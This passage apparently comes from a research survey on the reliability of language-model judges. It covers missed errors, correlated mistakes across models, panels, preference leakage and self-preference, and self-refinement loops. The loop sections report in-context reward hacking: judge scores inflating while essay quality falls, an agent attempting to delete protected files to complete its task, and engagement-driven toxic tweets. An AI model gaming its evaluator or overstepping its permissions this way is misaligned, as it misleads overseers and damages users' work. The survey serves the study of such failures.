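A judge that ignores presentation could still miss mistakes in the content. AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models check feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty school programs. The judges recognised over 96% of correct feedback but caught under 25% of incorrect feedback, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*. If 80% of a generator's outputs were good, a judge that recognised 96% of good outputs and caught 25% of bad ones would pass about 92% of all outputs, and about one in six of those it passed would be wrong.

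A judge that approves nearly everything can still have high overall accuracy if most outputs are good. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately against known answers, both overall and for each line of a checklist. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a high ranking on general ability does not predict skill at catching wrong feedback. Even powerful judges were wrong more than half of the time on a deliberately hard set of comparisons in *BiasScope*, though this doesn't show how often they fail on ordinary work.

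Judges miss some faults because of the information they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice out-of-date documents, and gave them a record with gaps that hid planted faults. The record caused Claude to miss eight faults it had otherwise caught, and it caught seven of them again after changes such as a warning that the record was incomplete. Gemma caught at most five of 24 faults however the researchers presented the record. With the warning, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught faults they had missed, but they also started raising false alarms again.

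### When the judge can't do the task

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a model as a judge by treating its answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks a generator's answer as correct when it matches its own. A weaker generator gets 60 right, and the judge gave the same answer on 55 of those. Both models are wrong on 15 other questions. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of them, the judge credits those too, and the generator scores 64. A stronger generator gets 90 right, but the judge gave the same answer on only 76 of those. Even with a few shared mistakes added, it scores about 80.

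This effect comes partly from using the judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge that reads a worked solution might recognise a correct answer it couldn't have produced. Still, a development loop that relies on the judge's own knowledge can reject changes that make the generator better than the judge.

A reference answer supplies knowledge that the judge lacks, but it also introduces its own errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely only on references mark down correct answers that the references omit. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges a false reference solution to physics questions. Every judge's marks were further from the human marks than when it had no solution, because the judges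 deferred to the false one instead of working out the physics.

The false solution affected the ranking of the students' answers less. For Gemini, the correlation with the human ranking fell from 0.85 without a solution to 0.74 with the false one. A faulty answer key may therefore do less harm in a loop that only compares two versions than in one that uses a pass mark.

### Shared errors

A second model helps only when it detects the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that failing models chose the same wrong option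 87% of the time.

More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, and also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. Some of the trend could arise because accurate models miss fewer easy questions, so a larger share of their errors is on questions with one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models were marked wrong on 160 questions, and all 37 gave the same answer to one of those questions.

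For two models that each judge whether a claim is true, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often both accept a false claim:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both models accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%.

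Picking a second judge from another company, as is commonly advised, may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example with 20% error rates, lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A developer choosing a second judge should therefore look first at how many mistakes it makes on the task.

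Gorbett and colleagues can also find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model about a pair of claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But the test can't distinguish two models that confidently have the numbers the wrong way round from two models that are right. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, but contradictions of this kind could certify only 11%.

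### Panels of judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a larger panel adds. Nine models from seven families decided, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry the same information,

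$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

which rearranges the earlier formula for averaging $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6.

On that task the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar tasks the best judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.7 independent ones, which counts against the objection that many of the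 sentences are ambiguous and a "wrong" answer may be reasonable.

In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models scored 84% and the best single model scored 91%, although on 98% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Identifying the best model requires labelled answers, so without them a panel may still be safer than an arbitrarily chosen judge.

Panels have also done well. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German law exams in which pooling three models' marks raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best of the three, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pooling probably works better for marks on a scale than for choices between options, because one model's strictness can offset another's leniency, but a wrong option still wins if most of the panel chose it. In AICET's tests, a correction based on a small amount of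 human-labelled data beat every ensemble of models.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a generator because of the data the generator was trained on. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model, or a relative of it, later judges the student, the student may score well because it has picked up the stronger model's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

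For each pair of students, Li and colleagues compared each student's win rate when its own teacher was the judge with its average win rate across both teachers. A student that wins 60% of contests judged by its own teacher and 40% judged by the other has an average of 50%, so its own teacher's rate is 20% above that average. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage difference for the two students.

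With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini. If the two students were evenly matched, each would win about 62% of the time when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was −0.1%, so the effect doesn't appear with every pair of teachers. Replacing the teacher as judge with another model from the same series reduced the score from 23.6% to 8.9%, and using a model from an older series of the same family reduced it to 2.8%. When a student's answers were used to train another student, the score was still 19% to 22%. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) also found only a slight preference for stories from a judge's own model family.

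Training on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, instead of on its written answers, lowered the score to 5.2%. Mixing in other data lowered the score in proportion, but no amount of the teacher's data was clearly safe.

The judges could hardly recognise their own students' answers, so asking them about conflicts of interest won't reveal much. A small classifier, however, was right 82% of the time about which of three students had written an answer. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for much of the effect. Judges may also prefer their own outputs directly, but measuring that requires separate controls for quality.

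### What an optimiser can do with a bias

The tests use edits that researchers chose in advance, so the judges' error rates may not hold once an optimiser searches for outputs the judge will accept. AICET's judges missed over three-quarters of incorrect feedback on average, but they might miss some kinds of error nearly every time.

Biases of the same size can also have very different effects in a loop. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, order bias mostly adds noise, because an optimiser that rewrites prompts can't control which answer the judge reads first. But if the judge favours detailed lists, the optimiser can add "Answer in a detailed list" to the prompt and benefit from that bias on every output.

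Counting reversed verdicts can miss a bias that training can exploit. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effects of citations, order, claimed majorities and emotional tone. On about a fifth of the prompts, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 0.10. If a developer uses that probability as a training reward, adding a cue can increase the reward without changing which answer wins.

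The judge's criticisms can also do direct harm. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that when a judge lacked the evidence it needed, automatic revisions based on its reports could leave the work worse than before, and that the harm seemed to grow with the degree of automation. The paper recommends checking each revision with something outside the loop.

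## Tests of self-preference: how large it is and how to measure it

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others' of equal quality. It can affect loops that use the same model as generator and judge. The effect largely cancels out when both candidates come from that model, as when the housing office compares two prompts, but it matters when the loop compares the model's output with another model's or with a person's correction. The loop may then keep the model's version even though it is no better.

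### The first findings

*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, 2024) reported that models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own news summaries and favoured them when judging. According to *Manipulating self preference in LLMs*, models favoured their own text even where human readers saw no difference in quality, and those that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds that further training strengthened both the recognition and the preference.

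Later researchers have mostly argued about how much of this self-preference is bias, since a model may rate its own output higher because that output is better.

### Why choosing one's own answer proves little

Suppose a judge and another model answer the same questions, and we keep 60 pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. The judge's own answer is right in 40 pairs and wrong in 20. The judge then compares the answers in each pair without author labels. It picks its own answer in 38 of the 40 pairs where that answer is right and in 9 of the 20 where it is wrong.

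The judge's raw self-preference is 47 out of 60, or 78%. Its answers deserved to win 67% of the time, so the excess is about 12 percentage points:

$$\frac{9}{60} - \frac{2}{60} \approx 0.12.$$

The judge chose its own answer in nine comparisons where it was worse, and rejected it in two where it was better. Harmful self-preference means choosing one's own output when it is worse. The judge's answer was worse in 20 comparisons, so its rate of harmful self-preference is 9 out of 20, or 45%.

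A judge that chose at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time, so even 45% doesn't prove favouritism. To isolate the effect of authorship, we can replace the judge's answer in each of those 20 pairs with an equally wrong answer from a third model. If the judge picks the replacement in 8 of the 20 pairs, or 40%, authorship accounts for only 5 of the 45 percentage points.

All nine bad verdicts harm a loop, whatever their cause, but how a developer should fix them depends on the cause. Switching to an equally skilled outside judge would prevent about one of the nine, while preventing the other eight would require a judge that is better at the task.

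### Tasks with a known answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference on tasks whose answers can be checked without a judge: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and was not told which model wrote which answer.

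Models that solved more of the problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. They chose their own answers more often too, but those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in a decidable mathematics pair, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions.

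The figures of 97% and 86% are compatible because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose a model is right in 96 of 100 decidable pairs, and chooses its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four. Then 96 of its 99 choices of itself (97%) are justified, while its harmful rate is three of four (75%).

Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret the high harmful rates as overconfidence that grows with ability. But the questions a model gets wrong are often hard for it, so it may be just as bad at judging anyone else's answers to them.

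### How much is due to authorship

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by swapping in wrong or inferior answers from other models, as in the example with 8 out of 20. They reran four earlier studies with 16 models on nine datasets, making 37,448 comparisons in total. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 54% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. The 54% is lower than the 86% in the original study, probably because Roytburg and colleagues average the probabilities a judge assigns instead of counting its final verdicts. For nine of the eleven judges in mathematics, the excess over other models' wrong answers was negative or too small to distinguish from chance.

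*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* has a headline figure of 89.6% but describes it in different ways. The introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty, and the conclusion accordingly puts the share above the control at 10.4%. The abstract seems to state the reverse, that the results that remain statistically significant make up 89.6% of the total. The lay summary on the conference's page for the paper gives a third version, in which 89.6% of reported instances lack the signature of real self-preference.

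The detailed results, which give the drop in each model's harmful rate on each dataset after subtracting the control, support the introduction. The average drop across the seven datasets other than news summaries is about 89.6%.

Judges varied widely around this average. Some chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own, which counts as a fall of more than 100% and offsets the bias that remains elsewhere. Capping these falls at 100% lowers the average fall to about 85%. Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess of 23 points on the knowledge questions, and so did Gemma-2-9B on open-ended requests.

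The 2024 finding about news summaries reversed under the control. GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries slightly less than half of the time, but it picked other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. The size of this reversal is doubtful because the replacement summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and could be better than GPT-4's even when they were worse than the summaries they competed with.

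The control may also remove more than uncertainty. If the judge and another model share a misconception, the judge can confidently choose either one's wrong answer. After subtracting the control, measured self-preference is then zero, but an automated development loop would still keep the mistake.

### Answers of equal quality

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 requests, such as one for an easy way to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other.

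Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, judging each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often the model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they took pairs of answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair, and counted how often the judge chose that answer both times.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference either way.

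Some of these scores mean little because the judging model could hardly tell good answers from bad. When one answer was at least 2.5 points better than the other, seven of the twenty models picked the better one less than 80% of the time, and four of those seven did little better than guessing.

The markers could also be wrong about which answers are equal. The majority verdict of three human experts matched the markers' classification in about 80% of deliberately close cases. The baseline also doesn't correct for a judge's other preferences, such as one for long answers. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so that preference averages out of the baseline, but it adds to the judge's measured self-preference if the judge's own answers happen to be long.

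*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a more uniform effect in medicine. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked the eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it, and all eight models favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

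Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model can't appear biased just because it writes well. But the comparison doesn't show whether the model that wrote the answer or the other seven models judged it correctly. A model that favors complete answers will probably try to write them, and it may then rank its own answers highly for their completeness alone.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference without having models write anything. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this thirty times. They then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's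 selections among the best.

Chae and colleagues then controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied. The remaining self-preference averaged 0.003 points. Including those two judges raised it to 0.18 points. However, another analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference when it let the bias differ between judges.

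### Corrections to a model's own draft

Many loops ask a model to revise its work without comparing it with a rival's. If models resisted valid corrections to their own drafts, these loops would keep mistakes that a reviewer had already found. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this using instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or including a particular word. (They also cite earlier work in which repeated self-revision amplified self-bias.)

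Guey and Bougault collected drafts that broke an instruction. For each draft, they found a small edit that, according to a checking program, fixed the fault without breaking any other instruction. The model that had written the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from another family, which had not written the draft, also decided whether to accept it.

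Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the correct fixes, while models that hadn't written them rejected 20.4%. The gap is −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). A positive gap would mean that models defend their own drafts. This is a useful negative result, but Guey and Bougault warn that they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

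That is more cautious than the interval alone requires, but the caution is justified because the outsiders differed greatly in strictness. They rejected between 9% and 44% of the fixes, depending on whose drafts they were reviewing, while the authors rejected between 14% and 18%. Comparing an author with a strict outsider could hide the author's reluctance to accept fixes. An effect below the detection limit could also matter in practice. If authors rejected ten percentage points more fixes than outsiders, a loop that offered 1,000 correct fixes would lose an extra 100.

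The rejections look fairly reasonable. In 38 of 39 cases, the author objected to a flaw in the fix, such as an edit that added a required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models in the test, sorted these reasons, so the count depends on a language-model judge. The experiment doesn't cover revisions of style and argument, or the strongest models, which make too few mistakes of this kind to test.

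### Are stronger models fairer?

The studies disagree most about how self-preference changes with a model's size and ability. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found less self-preference in larger models. It compared the win rate that each judge gave its own answers with the win rate that a panel of three outside models gave them. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, their win rates exceeded the panel's by 41.7 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 14 billion. However, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference increased with ability, and Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias.

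Much of the conflict comes from how the studies treat judges that are guessing. Suppose a very small model's answers deserve to win 5 of 100 comparisons, but the model can't judge quality and picks at random. It gives its own answers about 50 wins, 45 more than they deserve, without any favouritism. Something like this probably happened with the smallest Qwen model. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the released data from *Beyond the Surface* and found that this model chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, and other models' inferior answers equally often.

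The trend reverses when guessing is removed. On the same set of requests, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights had no excess, while those with 7, 14 and 32 billion had excesses of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. On the knowledge questions, the excess rose from 2.8 points at 3 billion weights to 19.3 at 72 billion.

A stronger judge can be the better choice even if it has a higher harmful rate, meaning that it picks its own answer more often when that answer is wrong. If a weak judge's own answer is wrong in 60 of 100 decidable pairs and it picks that answer in 30 of them, its harmful rate is 50%. If a strong judge's own answer is wrong in 10 of the 100 pairs and it picks that answer in eight of them, its harmful rate is 80%, but it makes only eight harmful choices, compared with the weak judge's 30.

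A model's overall strength is a poor guide to its bias as a judge. Of the 13 models that could reliably identify a clearly better answer in tests by Yang and colleagues, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral. Bias can also differ between versions: it was only +0.02 for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 but +0.23 for the later DeepSeek-V3.2. Developers therefore need to test the exact version of the judge they use, and retest after an update.

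### Possible causes

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges favour familiar wording. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given language model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Ansari and colleagues cite a finding that judges give low-perplexity answers higher ratings than people do. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites related work on how a text's likelihood biases evaluation, and on judges that favour their own model family even when they use a rubric. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favour text from other models that write like it does. The leakage experiments by Li and colleagues fit this prediction, since judges favoured student models trained on the judges' own answers.

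Self-recognition may also cause self-preference. In the 2024 studies, models that recognised their own text better also favoured it more, but familiar wording could cause both. The judges in the leakage experiments could hardly recognise their students' answers, so a similar bias can arise without recognition.

Telling a judge that it wrote something does affect its scores. In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled selections as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, sometimes falsely. The same selections scored about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale with the first label, regardless of who had made them, and the difference was in this direction for all ten judges. Without labels, the judges showed no self-preference, even though a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A recognisable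 pattern of choices was therefore not enough to produce self-preference.

Style seems to account for part of the effect in written answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style. An "attractive" style reduced the excess for Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and a humorous one reduced it from 8.4 to 5.9 for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. Some preference remained, which suggests that content matters too.

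The same study looked at attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input contributes to a model's next word. Each of two Llama models gave more attention to its own answers than the other model gave to those same answers. This is a correlation in two closely related models, and the preference could as easily cause the higher attention as result from it.

A commenter on the forum page for *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggested a simpler explanation for self-preference. A judge may evaluate an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and checking whether the results match. Two runs of the same model agree more often than runs of two different models, so the judge would approve its own answers more often even if it doesn't recognise them as its own.

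Roytburg and colleagues ran a version of their control using only replacement answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's own, so that the two differed only in how they reached it. Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own answer by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. The other eight judges showed no preference for their own answers. Agreement about the result can't explain the three preferences, but the wording or the steps of the reasoning might.

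### Reasoning before the verdict

A remedy that targets authorship can remove only the part of the harmful rate that authorship causes. In the example with 60 pairs, that is one bad verdict out of nine. Asking the judge to reason before it decides could prevent more bad verdicts, because it might also help the judge with the difficult questions.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered harmful self-preference in every judge they tested on mathematics and knowledge questions. Models trained to produce long chains of reasoning had the lowest rates.

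The results are less consistent after controlling for how well the judge evaluates other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced Llama-3.3-70B's excess on the knowledge questions from 23 to 10 points. But in mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's excess rose from 9 to 19 points, and Qwen2.5-14B's from about −3 to 18. The mathematics results without reasoning are based on fewer than 30 wrong answers for each of these two models, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

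Yang and colleagues also found that asking the judge for reasoning sometimes increased self-preference slightly. Replacing the overall verdict with five separate questions worked better. The judge chose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of the five won. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. The reduction for LongCat was 70%, so the average for the other three was much lower.

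Written criteria alone don't remove the bias. The medical judges favoured their own answers with and without a rubric, and Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which self-preference persisted even with yes-or-no criteria meant to be objective.

### Hiding who wrote what

The simplest precaution is to remove names and phrases such as "your previous answer". This takes almost no effort, and the label experiment by Chae and colleagues is a good reason to do it. But most of the studies above had already hidden the authors' names, so anonymity doesn't eliminate self-preference.

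Revealing the models' names in the medical rankings reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 positions. This need not contradict the label experiment. A name such as "Claude Opus 5" has a reputation attached, and the judge may not recognize the name as its own, whereas the label "your own selection" is explicit.

Rewriting both answers in one style hides who wrote them better than removing names does, but another model has to do the rewriting, and it may change a fact or fix a fault that the judge should have seen. At the housing office, the rewrite itself could introduce the invented "28 May" deadline.

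### Steering the judge's activations

Researchers can also change an open model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads text. Barzdukas and colleagues compared the activations behind biased and unbiased verdicts and used the contrast to build a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they add to the activations while the model judges. They tested several vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They used three models from other families to establish which summary was better.

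Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary, but they also reversed 47% to 93% of the justified ones and 20% to 50% of its correct choices of the other summary. A written reminder about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified choices. Training the judge on examples of better verdicts corrected 49% of them, but also reversed 11% of the justified choices of its own summary and 8% of the correct choices of the other summary.

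In the example with 60 pairs, the judge gives 49 correct verdicts, 38 for its own answer and 11 for the other model's. The vector that did the least damage to justified choices would correct nearly all nine unjustified choices, but it would also reverse about 18 of the 38 and five or six of the 11. The number of correct verdicts would drop to about 34, compared with about 48 under the training method. A developer who looked only at the 97% would choose the vector and end up with a much less accurate judge.

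### Statistical correction

The last approach adjusts the scores after the judges have given them. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers in pairs, and converted the verdicts into ratings with the Elo system used in chess. A small neural network then adjusted how much each verdict changed the ratings, based on how similar the two answers were to the judge's own answer. The network learned to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

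Before the correction, judges rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the average rating the others gave them. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. On 100 questions the network had not trained on, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method, like a panel of judges, can't remove a bias that most of the judges share, and that it may pull a fairer judge towards that bias. They also expect judges that were already very good to lose some accuracy. Greater agreement between the judges therefore doesn't prove that their ratings have improved, and a developer still needs human rankings to find out.

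## Experiments on loops that revise outputs and prompts

Most of the tests so far examined judges outside a loop. Loops that revise an answer or a prompt are the easiest to study, because the model's weights stay the same and researchers can give every version a reference score afterwards.

### Self-revision without outside help

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, followed six models as they criticised and rewrote their own work. The models translated from languages such as Yoruba and Javanese, wrote texts that had to include about 30 given concepts, and solved mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues defined self-bias as the average gap between a model's score for its own output and the output's true quality,

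$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\right),$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the model's score for output $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the true score. Many slight underestimates and a few huge overestimates can average to zero, so a second statistic, distance skewness, measures how lopsided the gaps are. Self-bias in this sense is broader than self-preference, since a model that overrates everyone's work also has it.

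Scores ranged from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect, and a revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher. A graduate student marked 50 of each model's Yoruba translations before and after ten rounds. GPT-4's overestimate of its own translations grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the human marks showed no measurable improvement. In one case, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that used to be diabetic as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Both GPT-4 and the human marker gave it −11. Two revisions later, the translation called the rats "non-diabetic" but still said they had developed diabetes. The human marker again gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0.

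Part of this growth follows from the rule for accepting revisions, which only lets the model's own score rise. If quality stays flat, the gap has to widen. The gap also grew when models wrote several translations and picked the one they scored highest. Llama 2 7B's overestimate rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32, as the winner's curse predicts.

Xu and colleagues then replaced the model's criticism with feedback from an outside program that had access to a correct translation. The program marked where the errors were and how serious they were, but didn't supply corrections. GPT-4 fixed the sentence about the mice in two rounds, and its human-assigned score rose from −11 to −1. GPT-3.5 and Gemini also improved. Few real loops have a correct translation to draw on, so the experiment mainly shows that these models could use accurate criticism when given it. Larger versions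 of Llama 2 had less self-bias, and the largest stopped getting worse after about five rounds.

Self-revision did make the translations more fluent. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a similar result for literary translation, where nine models improved style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. They also report that few papers now study self-correction without outside information, and that almost every new system bases its criticism on something external, such as the results of running code or a document it looks up.

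In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) measured how much a text changes when a model keeps revising it. Three small models produced 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In the sequences with no outside information, the change per round fell by 55% between the first two rounds and rounds six and seven. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly. In the other sequences, a single outside check in the third round, such as a calculation, led to a 28% rebound in the amount of change. This rebound was in wording, so it doesn't show that the answers improved. DeVilling also instructed the models not to add new information in ordinary rounds, which probably discouraged change.

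### Higher scores for worse essays

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. One copy of the model marked each draft against a rubric and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote the essay. Three human annotators marked each draft using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

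The judge's marks rose well above the human marks and stayed there, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Pan and colleagues call this divergence in-context reward hacking because it happens within a conversation and involves no training.

Another copy of GPT-3.5 read each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore judge these essays about as people did, and the shared conversation seems to have inflated the scores given inside the loop. The gap grew when the writer and the judge shared more history, and it was no longer statistically significant when they saw different amounts. These results suggest that having a fresh copy of the judge read only the latest draft would be an easy check. But the fresh judge had no influence on the revisions here,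 and its marks might also become inflated if a loop optimised them.

GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but human raters gave its later drafts higher marks. The experiment used only 23 starting essays and two models, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between the models comes from ability.

Other researchers use "in-context reward hacking" to describe an agent becoming more helpful but less safe over a series of steps. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, recount two examples from 2024. GPT-4 wrote increasingly toxic tweets when its goal was engagement, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. In the tweet example, the proxy score may measure engagement accurately but leave out toxicity.

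To limit these side effects, Wan and colleagues have the model list three to five safety constraints before it starts. The model then writes several candidates, combines and alters them, and selects for both safety and effectiveness. With this method, the share of tweet sequences that became more toxic fell from 76% to 37% for GPT-4 and from 85% to 53% for Llama 3.1. Random drift would give about 50%.

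A simpler baseline, a prompt that puts safety ahead of the task, reduced toxicity more than the new method for two of the four models. Toxicity was 42% rather than 46% for GPT-3.5, and 35% rather than 43% for Qwen2.5. The new method had a clearer advantage when agents used tools, where it reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 22–33% to 4–7%. The simpler prompt matched it for GPT-3.5 but left rates of 15–17% for the other models. GPT-4o helped select the actions and GPT-4 detected the unsafe ones, so the two may share errors, although GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators 92.5% of the time in a separate check.

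### Eight versions of a table

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) uses a task that a program can mark, unlike essay writing, where there is no single correct answer and people have to judge quality. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into HTML, the code behind web pages. The test used 476 tables from FinTabNet, a dataset of company reports, and 272 from OmniDocBench, which covers a mixture of documents such as textbooks and newspapers.

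The same model acted as the judge. It received the picture and the latest HTML, but not the correct table, and returned a score out of 100 and a list of errors. The generator then used the list to write a new version. The first version and seven revisions gave eight outputs for each table.

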